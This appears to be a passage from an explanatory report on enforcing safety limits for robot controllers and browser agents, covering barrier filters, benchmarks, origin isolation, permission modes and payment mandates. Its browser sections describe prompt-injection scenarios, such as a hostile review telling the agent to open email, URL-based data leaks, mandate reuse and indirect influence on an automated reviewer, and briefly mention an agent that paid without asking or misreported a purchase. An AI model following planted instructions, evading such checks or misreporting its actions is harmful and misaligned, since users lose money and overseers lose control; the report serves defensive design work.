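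The original Simplex design kept the fallback controller running until someone manually re-enabled the main one. That is sensible after an unexplained fault, but it would strand a canteen robot every time somebody walked past. Phan and colleagues return control to the main controller automatically, under a stricter condition than the one for switching to the fallback. Their simulated rover, with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, switches to its fallback when it would come within 0.41 m of an obstacle at full speed. It switches back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The difference is the distance the rover covers in five control steps at top speed. With a single threshold, the robot could switch back and forth several times a second.

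Phan and colleagues' main addition to Simplex is retraining. While the fallback controller drives, the neural network keeps outputting commands that the rover does not carry out, and a training module penalises every command that would have triggered a switch to the fallback. The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the fallback took over in 456 of those runs, which supplied about 71,000 updates. They then ran the network on its own from 1,000 positions. Retraining reduced the number of runs that would have triggered a switch from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970.

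This network had two layers of 64 units and always faced the same 12 round obstacles, so the result is weak evidence about retraining a model with billions of weights during lunch. If a network changes while the robot is working, earlier tests of its ordinary behaviour no longer apply, even though the decision module still enforces the limits. For the canteen, it would be more prudent to log the rejected commands, retrain the model overnight and test it again before the next shift.

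Proving that the fallback controller is safe can be the hardest part of the design. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, or machines under software control.) At each step, the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the main controller's next command and leaves the machine in a condition it can hold indefinitely. For the canteen robot, this might be "take the proposed step, then slow to a halt with the tray level". The decision module simulates the sequence. If it is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or if the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

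The robot always has a checked plan to fall back on, even if both controllers fail at once. Mehmood and colleagues prove this by induction. The robot starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. In a simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle at the same time. Two of them collided when the networks flew unsupervised, but with the decision module all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. But the module needs an accurate model of how the machine moves and enough computing power to simulate it at every step.

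### Correcting each command

Switching is abrupt. If the model drives the canteen robot slightly too fast past a chair, slowing the robot a little would be enough. A safety filter instead changes each unsafe command as little as possible. Many filters for robot arms rely on a control barrier function.

The idea is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let $d$ be the distance to an obstacle and $d_{\min}$ the margin, and define $h = d - d_{\min}$. This quantity is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. When the robot approaches at speed $v$, $h$ shrinks at the rate $\dot{h} = -v$. The filter requires that

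$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha h,$$

where the gain $\alpha$ is a positive number that the builder chooses. The robot may use up its remaining distance quickly while there is plenty left, and not at all once it reaches the edge. Solving the inequality gives $h(t) \geq h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. A robot that starts inside the envelope therefore stays inside. A function $h$ is a control barrier function if the robot always has some command available that satisfies the inequality.

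Substituting the speed gives the limit $v \leq \alpha(d - d_{\min})$. With a gain of $\alpha = 2$ per second, an obstacle $d = 0.5$ m away and a margin of $d_{\min} = 0.2$ m, the robot may approach at no more than 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 m/s.

The gain $\alpha$ must be low enough that the brakes can produce the deceleration it requires. A robot that follows the limit exactly slows down at a rate of $\alpha v$, so at 1 m/s a gain of 2 requires 2 m/s², the most that the brakes in the earlier example can produce. A gain of 10 would allow full speed until the obstacle was 0.3 m away, but that robot needs 0.35 m to stop, so it would hit the table even though the formula implies that it is safe.

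In more than one dimension, the filter has a choice of corrections. It picks the permitted velocity $u$ closest to the model's command $u_{\text{model}}$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{model}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot u \geq -\alpha h(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction $h$ grows fastest, here directly away from the obstacle. If the model commands 0.4 m/s straight ahead in the example above, the filter changes nothing. If it commands 1.0 m/s ahead and 0.5 m/s to the left, the filter lowers the forward part to 0.6 m/s and keeps the sideways part, so the robot starts to move around the obstacle. The filter computes this correction by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that takes an ordinary processor a millisecond or two for one arm.

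Sometimes the problem has no solution. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, $h$ shrinks even when the robot stands still, and the limit becomes $v \leq 0.6 - 1.6 = -1.0$ m/s. The robot would have to back away at 1 m/s or faster. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the limit, so the builder has to decide in advance what the software does in that case.

A barrier function checks how quickly a command would use up the remaining distance at that moment. Reachability analysis computes everywhere the robot and the person could be in the next fraction of a second, given limits on their speed and on measurement errors, and the motion is allowed only if those regions stay apart. In 0.6 seconds, someone who walks at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 0.96 m of where they started. Reachability analysis doesn't require a well-chosen function $h$, but generous limits produce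 large regions and many false stops. A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead and looks for the command closest to the model's that still lets the robot reach a safe state. It can find a way around an obstacle that a barrier function only slows down for, but it has to solve a larger problem for each command.

### Tests on vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (2025) introduced AEGIS, a system that puts a barrier filter behind a vision-language-action model. Later work commonly uses it for comparison. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the obstacle the arm is most likely to hit. AEGIS locates that obstacle in three dimensions and fits an ellipsoid around it, and a barrier function keeps the gripper away from the ellipsoid. AEGIS does not protect the rest of the arm or track an obstacle that moves after the task starts.

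Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extend the protection to the whole arm and to every obstacle the sensors can detect. They obtain $h$ by solving Poisson's equation over the free space around the robot. The same equation gives the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls stay at zero degrees. $h$ is zero on every obstacle's surface, positive everywhere else, and smooth, as a barrier function must be. The filter then applies the barrier condition at many points along the arm and on whatever the gripper is holding.

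They tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a simulated set of 16 tabletop tasks with obstacles either near the target or along the arm's route, in 1,600 episodes per method. The model was π0.5, a successor to π0. The robot avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes with the filter, compared with 23.1% without a filter and 73.0% with AEGIS.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used the same model and a similar simulator, but moved the hazard during most episodes. Its filter guards the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks one hazard by following patches of its surface between camera images. Across six patterns of motion, collisions fell from 65.62% of episodes without the filter to 27.27% with it. Task success was 62.93% without the filter and 61.38% with it. This difference was not statistically significant, but the test could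 not establish that the rates were equivalent.

| Test | Filter | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still obstacles | None | 76.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| | AEGIS | 27.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| | VLPSA | 8.8% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| Six hazard-motion patterns | None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| | AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| | Multi-link | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

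The two halves of the table count collisions differently, so results can only be compared within each half. In the upper half, VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed no more tasks safely. Its extra caution mostly turned collisions into unfinished tasks. In 39% of its episodes the arm hit nothing but did not finish the task, compared with 19% for AEGIS. That is a good trade in a canteen, where an unfinished task means a plate is left dirty. The comparison slightly favors AEGIS, because Wilkinson and colleagues gave it the correct obstacle instead of letting a model name one.

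VLPSA's collision avoidance dropped from 91.2% to 76.7% when Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the calculation. A filter for the canteen arm that ignores the stack of plates in its gripper would likewise fail to check whether the plates will hit something.

Agarwal's definition of a collision includes any episode in which the hazard shifted by more than 1 mm, even if the simulator recorded no contact with the robot. When only recorded contacts are counted, the rate fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. Better cameras would have prevented only a few of the remaining collisions. In the pattern where the hazard moved 300 mm away, the filter's collision rate was 22.44% with camera estimates and 18.43% with perfect knowledge of the hazard's shape and motion. Some of the other collisions may come from the elbow and upper arm, which have no ellipsoids, and from approximations in how the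 filter predicts the arm's movement.

A filter can be useless if its information about the scene is out of date. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that moved into the robot's way. In one group of tasks, the arm collided in 90.0% of episodes without a filter and in 90.5% with a filter that located the obstacle only at the start. With their filter, which updated every obstacle's position at each step, the arm collided in 30.5% of episodes.

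Park and colleagues determine which object the arm may touch by reading signals inside the vision-language-action model that show which object the arm is heading for. The filter treats all other objects as obstacles. This method is fast, but it makes the limit depend on the model again. If the model steers the arm toward a diner's hand instead of the plate beside it, the filter could exempt the hand. The software rightly treats everything as an obstacle when the signal is unclear, but a clear signal for the wrong object would still exempt that object.

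There is much less evidence from physical robots. On a small real arm, Agarwal counted contact with the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, but the filter also reduced the number of completed tasks from 13 to 11. Wilkinson and colleagues ran their filter on a full-size arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks without a collision. This demonstration cannot give a failure rate, but it did show the speeds that real hardware allows. The model produced new movements 10 times a second, the map of obstacles updated 40 times a second and the filter corrected commands 150 times a second. A filter like this could respond to the child who steps into the aisle just after a call to the model, because it corrects movements that are already in the queue.

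### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar positions

A vision-language-action model learns from demonstrations, which cover a fairly narrow band of arm positions. When a filter steers the arm around a bottle, the cameras show a view that was not in the demonstrations, and the model's next command becomes unreliable. The filter may have to correct that command too, which moves the arm even further from the demonstrated positions.

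Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect of a barrier filter on a real arm, with an obstacle blocking the direct route in every run. They trained π0.5 on 200 ordinary demonstrations of putting a sponge into a basket. Without the filter, the arm collided in all 20 runs and finished the task in 30% of them. With the filter, it never collided but finished the task in only 5% of runs. A different model, GR00T N1.5, still finished 40% with the filter, so the filter's effect on task completion depends on the model.

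Their remedy, InteR-VLA, changes the demonstrations and leaves the filter unchanged. They kept 50 of the ordinary demonstrations and replaced the other 150 with ones that took curved routes or passed to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way. π0.5's success rate with the filter rose from 5% to 65%. When the 150 new demonstrations went over and around real obstacles, it reached 75%, and on a second task, closing a drawer, it reached 90%. None of the 240 filtered runs with familiar types of obstacle ended in a collision.

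π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the varied demonstrations. Without it, the model avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs after the obstacle-free training and in 65% after the training with obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

Another remedy is to keep the robot on its intended path and change only its speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) calls this path-consistent safety filtering. The software turns each chunk of planned movements into a smooth path. It uses reachability analysis up to a thousand times a second to check whether the robot could continue for one more moment and then brake to a stop along that path before anyone could reach it. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed, so it always has a verified plan ready, as in Black-Box Simplex.

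In one real-world test of the method, an arm sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. The controller was a diffusion policy, which learns from demonstrations and produces movements in chunks, as many vision-language-action models do. It completed 80% of 30 runs with path-consistent braking and 43% with a barrier filter. Across all the real-world tests, the average success rate was 79% without braking and 80% with it, but without braking the robot broke its safety limits in every run. The controllers received camera images and joint angles but no speeds. This matters because slowing down might itself be an unfamiliar situation for a model that takes speed as an input.

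Braking along the path works only if the obstacle eventually leaves. A diner will withdraw an arm after a few seconds, but the robot would wait indefinitely behind a chair left in the aisle. For the canteen, it seems best to brake for people and steer around furniture, and to include some detours in the training demonstrations.

A third approach trains the controller to work with the filter. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated three carriers moving a shared load through gates and corridors. Their controllers were decision trees, which are far simpler than vision-language-action models. Adding a barrier filter cut collisions by 98.5% but lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%, because the carriers kept proposing moves that the filter had to change. Training that penalised such proposals and coordinated the carriers' learning raised the success rate to 71.0%, and collisions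 stayed rare.

Penalizing the network for its rejected commands is important. In a separate experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks only on the safe commands that had replaced their rejected ones. These networks still proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks trained on their own rejected commands, with a penalty attached, did so in none. A robot company that records only what its filtered robots did would lose the most useful part of the data, which is the commands the filter rejected.

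### What the guarantees assume

Each of these methods comes with a proof, and each proof has conditions that a real canteen can violate:

| Method | Perception | Motion | Motors and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The robot's state is known within fixed bounds | The fallback controller can recover from every state in which it takes over | Braking is at least as strong as assumed |
| Black-Box Simplex | The current state is known | The model of the machine covers every disturbance | Commands have the effect that the model predicts |
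| VLPSA's barrier filter | The map covers every obstacle, and the held object does not slip | Obstacles move slowly enough for the map to keep up | The joints follow the commanded speeds |
| Path-consistent braking | Errors in measuring people's positions stay within bounds | People do not exceed the assumed speed and acceleration | The arm follows its planned path within a known error |

Nearly all of these conditions are independent of the vision-language-action model, so the builder can replace the model without redoing the proof. This is the main advantage of putting the limit outside the model. The conditions do depend on the building, the load and the state of the floor.

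A wet floor can make the Simplex rule fail even when the decision module works as designed. If the canteen robot can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 0.60 m to react and stop. The rule switches at 0.55 m, so the robot reaches the table still moving at about 0.3 m/s. The 0.2 m margin covers moderate errors in the assumed braking rate, but it must also cover errors in measuring distance, and both can happen at once.

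Perception is probably the weakest condition in a public place. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that even perfect sensors cannot protect against an obstacle they never observe. A glass door or a toddler hidden behind a table could be such an obstacle. Their filter also assumes that a held object stays fixed in the gripper, but a wet plate may slip. Li and colleagues state a restriction that applies widely. Their guarantee holds for the predicted next state, and it extends to the real one only if someone can bound the prediction error.

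The proofs for barrier filters also assume that a permitted command exists. When none does, Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop, while Agarwal's software carries out the model's original command and records the event, which leaves the robot unprotected when the filter can find no safe option. That may be acceptable in a laboratory study of collision rates, but in a canteen the software should switch to a verified fallback controller. A barrier filter therefore works best inside a Simplex design, where the filter makes small corrections and the decision module takes over when they are no longer enough.

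### Hazards that depend on meaning

Suppose someone asks the canteen robot to bring a glass of water to a table where a student has left a laptop open. As with the pan of hot soup, the arm can stay within every limit on distance, speed and force and still do damage, because the danger depends on what the objects are. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, gives other examples, such as a box too heavy to lift or a cup of hot coffee that a robot should not hand to a child. Researchers call avoiding such hazards semantic safety.

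The obvious solution is to write the rules down in words. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) recounts that when roboticists were asked in 2009 about building in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, they replied that the laws are in English, so "how the heck do you program that?" Language models partly solve this problem because they take English as input. The paper introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, a large collection of images and questions about semantic safety, and uses it to compare "constitutions", sets of written rules for a robot's model to follow. It also uses a model to amend the rules automatically, partly by generating altered situations that expose a rule's weaknesses.

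Amending the rules tended to make them more general. "Do not carry water over a laptop" might become "keep anything that could spill away from anything a spill would damage", which also covers soup and a hearing aid. General rules catch more hazards but leave more to the model's judgement, and the models in *Look Before You Jump In* often went ahead despite dangers they could recognise.

A stronger design checks the plan outside the model that made it. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), combines a separate "root-of-trust" language model with a module that synthesises control plans from formal rules. The rules are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The rule for the laptop could be

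$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{holding open liquid} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{above laptop}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". A plan to pick up the glass, pass over the laptop and set the glass down breaks the rule at its second step. Software can establish this mechanically, and it will reach the same verdict every time, however persuasive the user's request was.

The logic is exact, but its inputs come from cameras and learned models. If the software mistakes a closed laptop for a tray, it treats "above laptop" as false throughout and the plan passes. A similar error occurred in Agarwal's tests, where the filter relied on a vision-language model to name the hazard. In 6 of 624 episodes, the model gave the same plausible but wrong phrase, and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate did not change, so it did not reveal these errors.

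Checking a plan's steps also misses what happens between them. If a plan specifies only "move the glass to the table", the arm may swing the glass over a laptop on the way. To prevent this, the software can add a forbidden column of space above the laptop whenever the gripper holds an open liquid, and the barrier filter treats the column like any other obstacle. If the glass is 0.3 m from the column, the margin is 0.1 m and the filter's gain is 2 per second, the arm may approach the column at no more than 0.4 m/s. The learned model then only has to recognise the laptop and the liquid. As with limits that a model adapts to the surroundings, the model should be able to add forbidden regions but never remove the permanent ones.

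Google DeepMind's latest robot models give a learned model a larger role in safety. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans a task and calls a vision-language-action model to carry out the movements. The accompanying safety technical report covers ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is physically possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The benchmark is closer to real use than a set of questions about pictures because it tests what the model does with its controls.

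Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. It also halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. This behavior is useful as an additional layer of safety but is a poor substitute for a scanner wired to the brakes. In a separate test of locating when an event occurs in a video, the model was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. That test did not measure reaction time, but errors of that size would matter in a safety stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

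Requests for human help work only when the system detects that the model is uncertain. If the model misclassifies the closed laptop as a tray with high confidence, the robot will not send a request. For such cases, the canteen robot's builder may prefer a cruder limit that relies less on object recognition, such as carrying drinks only in lidded cups.

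## Limiting what a browser agent can reach and do

Limits are easier to enforce cleanly in a browser than on a robot, because a browser can block a click before it has any effect on the website, while a moving robot needs distance to stop. Deciding which clicks to block is harder. A sensor can measure a robot arm's position, but a button labelled "Confirm" might save a delivery preference or place an order, and the browser's code handles both the same way. Builders therefore start with limits that software can check without understanding the page, such as which accounts and websites the agent can reach, and then add finer ones.

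### Layers for the printer errand

The printer errand needs very little access. The agent has to use a shop and the subscription company's website, and it may want to look up a part number on the printer maker's site. It has no need for the user's email, bank or medical records. An envelope for this errand could have seven layers:

| Layer | Setting for the errand | Harm it limits |
|---|---|---|
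| Separate browser profile | Logins for the shop and the subscription company only | Misuse of the user's other accounts |
| Permitted sites | Those two sites and the printer maker's | Visits to a site that an attacker runs |
| Data the agent may read | Pages from the three sites, without outside advertisements | Exposure to strangers' text |
| Sites it may act on | The shop and the subscription company | Orders and messages elsewhere |
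| Hidden passwords | A password manager fills them in | Theft of a password through the model |
| Forbidden actions | Opening accounts, deleting data, changing the delivery address | Lasting damage on a permitted site |
| Spending cap | $60 in total | Larger losses |

The first layer, a fresh browser profile, removes a lot of risk for little effort. A profile is a self-contained set of saved passwords, settings and cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a logged-in user. An agent in a fresh profile can't read the user's email, even if hostile text leads it to try, because that profile has never been used to log in to the email account.

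One strong limit is to keep the agent out of the user's own browser. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's current agent for longer tasks, runs a browser on a remote computer and has no access to the tabs, passwords or logins in the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's extension Claude in Chrome works inside the user's browser, so *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate profile without banking, healthcare or government accounts. Anthropic's desktop app also has a browser that doesn't include the user's own tabs and logins, according to the company's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*.

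Letting an agent use one's everyday browser can be more convenient than giving it a separate one. Sood (2026), in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, reports that Google's agent Gemini Spark can, with permission, use the accounts already signed in to Chrome. OpenAI also offers a mode that works in the user's regular Chrome. Signing in through a separate browser can be frustrating. MacStories' reviewer, in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, could not get the sign-in feature to work at all on a Mac, had more success on a phone, and found that some websites prevented the login. People who run into such problems may well give the agent their everyday browser instead.

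The separation also weakens with use. ChatGPT's cloud browser stays signed in to a site until the session expires, so after ten tasks it may be signed in to ten accounts. Clearing its cookies after each task restores the separation.

Browser agents now commonly keep passwords hidden from the model. ChatGPT pauses at a sign-in page and gives the user a form that sends the password straight to the remote browser, while a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. Chrome and Claude can rely on password managers that fill in the login without showing it to the model. Hiding the password stops hostile text from extracting it, but the agent can still do nearly everything a logged-in user can. The protection is most useful at sites that ask for the password again before someone changes an email address or closes an account.

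A company can also widen an envelope after people have come to rely on it. In July 2026, the launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ruled out signing in and paying. By August the browser could sign in, and the current page lists payments among the actions ChatGPT may take after confirmation. An organisation that approved the July product would have to assess it again.

### How Chrome keeps sites apart

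Browsers tell websites apart by origin, the combination of protocol, domain and port. A shop's product page and its payment page may have different origins. An advertisement on the product page may also have its own origin if it loads in an iframe, a frame that shows one site's content inside another's page. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin generally can't read another's data, which is why the advertisement can't read the shopper's order history.

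An agent weakens this separation because it can read in one tab and type in another, as a person does. If hostile text takes control of the agent, it can carry data across a boundary that no script could cross. Parker describes Chrome's remedy, which gives the agent two sets of origins for each task. The model may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable origins. It never receives iframes from origins outside both sets.

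For the printer errand, the design would work like this:

1. The planning model, which reads pages and chooses actions, proposes opening the shop.
2. A gating function judges whether the shop is relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly.
3. Chrome adds the shop to the read-writable set. It adds the printer maker's site to the read-only set, since the agent only has to look something up there.
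4. A review on the shop's page contains an instruction to open the user's email. If the planning model falls for it and proposes the email site, the gating function should find no connection with printers and refuse.

A count of the possible leaks shows what this achieves. Let $R$ be the read-only set and $W$ the read-writable set. Each writable origin can receive data from every other origin in the two sets, so the number of routes from one origin to another is

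$$|W|\,(|R| + |W| - 1).$$

An unrestricted agent in a browser with 20 logged-in services has 20 × 19 = 380 routes from one service to another. Limiting the errand to two writable origins and one read-only origin leaves 2 × (1 + 2 − 1) = 4 routes, none of which starts at the email account.

Chrome's first release tracked only the read-writable set. Parker does not say whether or how it restricted reading. If one set governed both reading and acting, an agent that only needed to check a part number on a site would also be able to order from it. If nothing restricted reading, advertisements and other outside content could still reach the model.

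Google has since restated the design without settling the matter. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes limiting the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task but does not mention separate sets for reading and acting. The post adds controls for companies. Rules that stop employees from sending sensitive data to outside services also apply to their agents, and an agent cannot open data that its user has no right to see. The second rule is a sensible limit, but it still lets the agent open everything the employee can, which is usually far more than one task needs.

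Even with origin sets, a hijacked model can leak private information by writing a web address. An address can carry data after the domain name, such as a search term, and the server receives that data as soon as the browser requests the page. Chrome uses a fixed check that involves no model to restrict the addresses the model writes to known, public ones. It also applies a relevance check when a page itself tries to send the browser to a new origin.

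Another component, the User Alignment Critic, is the model mentioned earlier that vetoes actions at odds with the user's goal. It is an automated reviewer, meaning an AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. If it vetoes a step, it returns feedback so that the planning model can try something else. After repeated failures, the planning model can hand control back to the user.

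The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't send it instructions directly through a page. This also leaves the Critic with little context. If the hostile review contains an instruction to use a different delivery address, the metadata might show only that the agent is about to fill in an address form at the right shop during a purchase, which looks normal. An attacker may also still be able to influence the Critic indirectly, because the planning model has read the page and its proposals shape what the Critic receives.

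Chrome keeps a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and asks the user before the agent opens one. This check is reliable for listed sites but doesn't cover any that Google has missed. Anthropic blocks Claude from some categories of site and acknowledges that it has probably missed some sites in them.

### Permissions in Claude in Chrome

Chrome's design builds most of its limits into the browser, while Claude in Chrome leaves more of them to the user's settings. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* sets out three modes:

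- **Manually approve:** Claude asks before it acts. In the older side panel, the user approves a plan that names the websites and the approach, and Claude then works within it. In the newer Cowork panel, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action once, allow everything on the website, or refuse.
- **Automatically approve:** An automated reviewer checks each action and blocks those it considers unsafe. Claude then looks for another way or asks the user. If it keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. This is the default in the Cowork panel.
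- **Skip all approvals:** Claude does not ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

Even on a site where the user has chosen "always allow", an agent needs approval to download a file, enter potentially sensitive information, or grant authorisations, such as letting one service use an account at another. Anthropic calls these protected actions. A separate rule, which applies in all three modes, also requires explicit permission for changes to permission settings, because an agent could otherwise remove its own limits.

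Whatever permissions the user has given, the guide also prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts, handling card or identity data, permanently deleting emails or files, or carrying out instructions it finds in emails or web pages. On company plans, administrators can restrict Claude to an approved list of sites or block particular ones.

It is less clear what enforces the prohibitions. Ordinary code can keep Claude away from a blocked domain, but no simple rule can recognise every purchase, let alone detect whether a click carries out an instruction from a web page. Nothing automatically checks actions in the "skip" mode, so some of these prohibitions probably depend on Claude's training. A prohibition that only the model upholds is not strictly an operating envelope. On its safety page, Anthropic gives a shorter list that leaves out purchases and reminds users that they are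 responsible for any purchases Claude makes. A cautious user would treat the ban on purchases as a strong default and still keep payment cards out of the browser profile.

### The same purchase in three products

Suppose the agent has found the right printer part for $45. The user's next step depends on the product:

| | Chrome's auto browse | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT's cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
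| Browser | The user's own | The user's own | A remote one with separate logins |
| Opening the shop | Chrome checks that the site is relevant | The user or an automated reviewer approves, unless the user has switched approvals off | ChatGPT asks the user by default |
| Paying $45 | The user takes over and presses the button | Claude may not pay, so the user does | ChatGPT pays after the user confirms in chat |
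| Cancelling the subscription | Chrome aims to ask first | Neither list names it, so the mode decides | OpenAI's rules call for confirmation |

The row on payment is less certain than it looks. 9to5Google (2026) reports that auto browse, Chrome's agent feature, requires the user to press the buy button. Google's *The new era of browsing* says more loosely that the feature pauses for confirmation or prompts the user to complete the purchase. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission. These statements are compatible if Chrome hands control to the user whenever it detects a purchase but sometimes fails to detect one. OpenAI likewise designed ChatGPT to ask before payments, but the model has to detect that the next click will make a payment, and Operator's model did not always ask when it should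 have.

The products also differ in what the user sees before paying. With Chrome and Claude, the user completes the purchase on the shop's own page, which shows the shop's total. A confirmation in chat may show only the agent's summary, which can be wrong, as Operator's was for the egg order.

The cancellation gets less protection than the purchase, although it might be harder to reverse if the company no longer offers the subscription's old price. In its default mode, Claude could go ahead once the automated reviewer judges that the click matches the request. For this errand, the user probably wants that, provided the agent cancels the right subscription.

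### Putting the limit in the payment

A payment system can enforce a spending cap without identifying which buttons on a web page make purchases. The simplest version is a prepaid card with $60 on it. The user also has to remove other cards from the shop account, or the agent could click "buy now" and charge a stored card without that limit.

*ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a recent OpenAI payment feature that requires the user's approval before each purchase. The user checks the basket, its price and the card that will pay, then confirms with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, only after this confirmation, so an agent that skips this step has no number to pay with. To cap spending as well, the token would have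 to fail for any amount above the approved total.

ChatGPT Wallet is initially available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Shops' fraud filters may reject a legitimate purchase. The per-purchase check may not last. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI ultimately wants agents to have more control.

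A user who isn't there to approve each purchase needs a limit they can sign in advance. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose. According to AP2's documentation, existing payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, and they cannot verify what authority an agent has. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets an agent prove its authority with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what it may do. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay.

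If the user is present, they approve one exact basket. If not, they approve an "open" mandate, a set of constraints for a basket that does not exist yet. The printer purchase would then take five steps:

1. The agent drafts the constraints, for example this part number, either of two shops, at most $60, before Friday.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model, shows the constraints to the user and obtains a signature. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use it.
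3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout document that lists the items and the total.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that document. It gives the payment part to the company that holds the user's card details and the checkout part to the shop, each with the user's open mandate.
5. The card company and the shop check the mandates in ordinary code. If either finds a violation, it rejects the purchase.

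The closed mandate contains a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document. For a checkout document $c$ and a stored fingerprint $h$, the checks for this purchase amount to

$$H(c) = h, \qquad \text{total}(c) \leq \$60, \qquad \text{shop}(c) \in M, \qquad t < t_{\text{exp}},$$

where $H$ computes the fingerprint, $M$ is the set of permitted shops, $t$ is the time of purchase and $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the deadline. If the shop raised the price from $45 to $55 after the agent had signed, the total would still satisfy the cap, but the fingerprint would no longer match.

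AP2 treats an agent run by a language model as a potential attacker, so these checks don't rely on the agent's honesty, with one apparent exception. The specification forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but a hijacked agent might ignore this rule. If it presented the same mandate for three baskets of $58, each would pass a $60 limit, and the user would lose $174. The card company therefore has to keep a record of which mandates it has already honoured.

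The protocol also doesn't limit what an agent does outside it. An agent that buys through a shop's ordinary checkout with a stored card never presents a mandate, and cancelling a subscription involves no payment. Even when a mandate is used, a loosely worded constraint can allow the wrong purchase. "A printer cartridge for at most $60" would permit the wrong cartridge at $45, while an exact part number would not.

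### What fixed rules and model checks can promise

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and programmers can test it thoroughly. If a bank's site isn't on the list of permitted sites, a browser that enforces the list won't open the site, however persuasive the text on a page may be. But a rule covers only what it checks, so a list of sites doesn't limit which buttons the agent clicks, and bugs in the code can break any rule.

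A model check can deal with meaning. It can notice that sending a message to a stranger has nothing to do with buying a printer part, even if nobody wrote a rule about messages. But it can only promise a rate. If each hostile attempt gets past the check with probability $q$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

A check that misses 1% of attempts would let through at least one of 50 independent attempts about 40% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works will reuse it.

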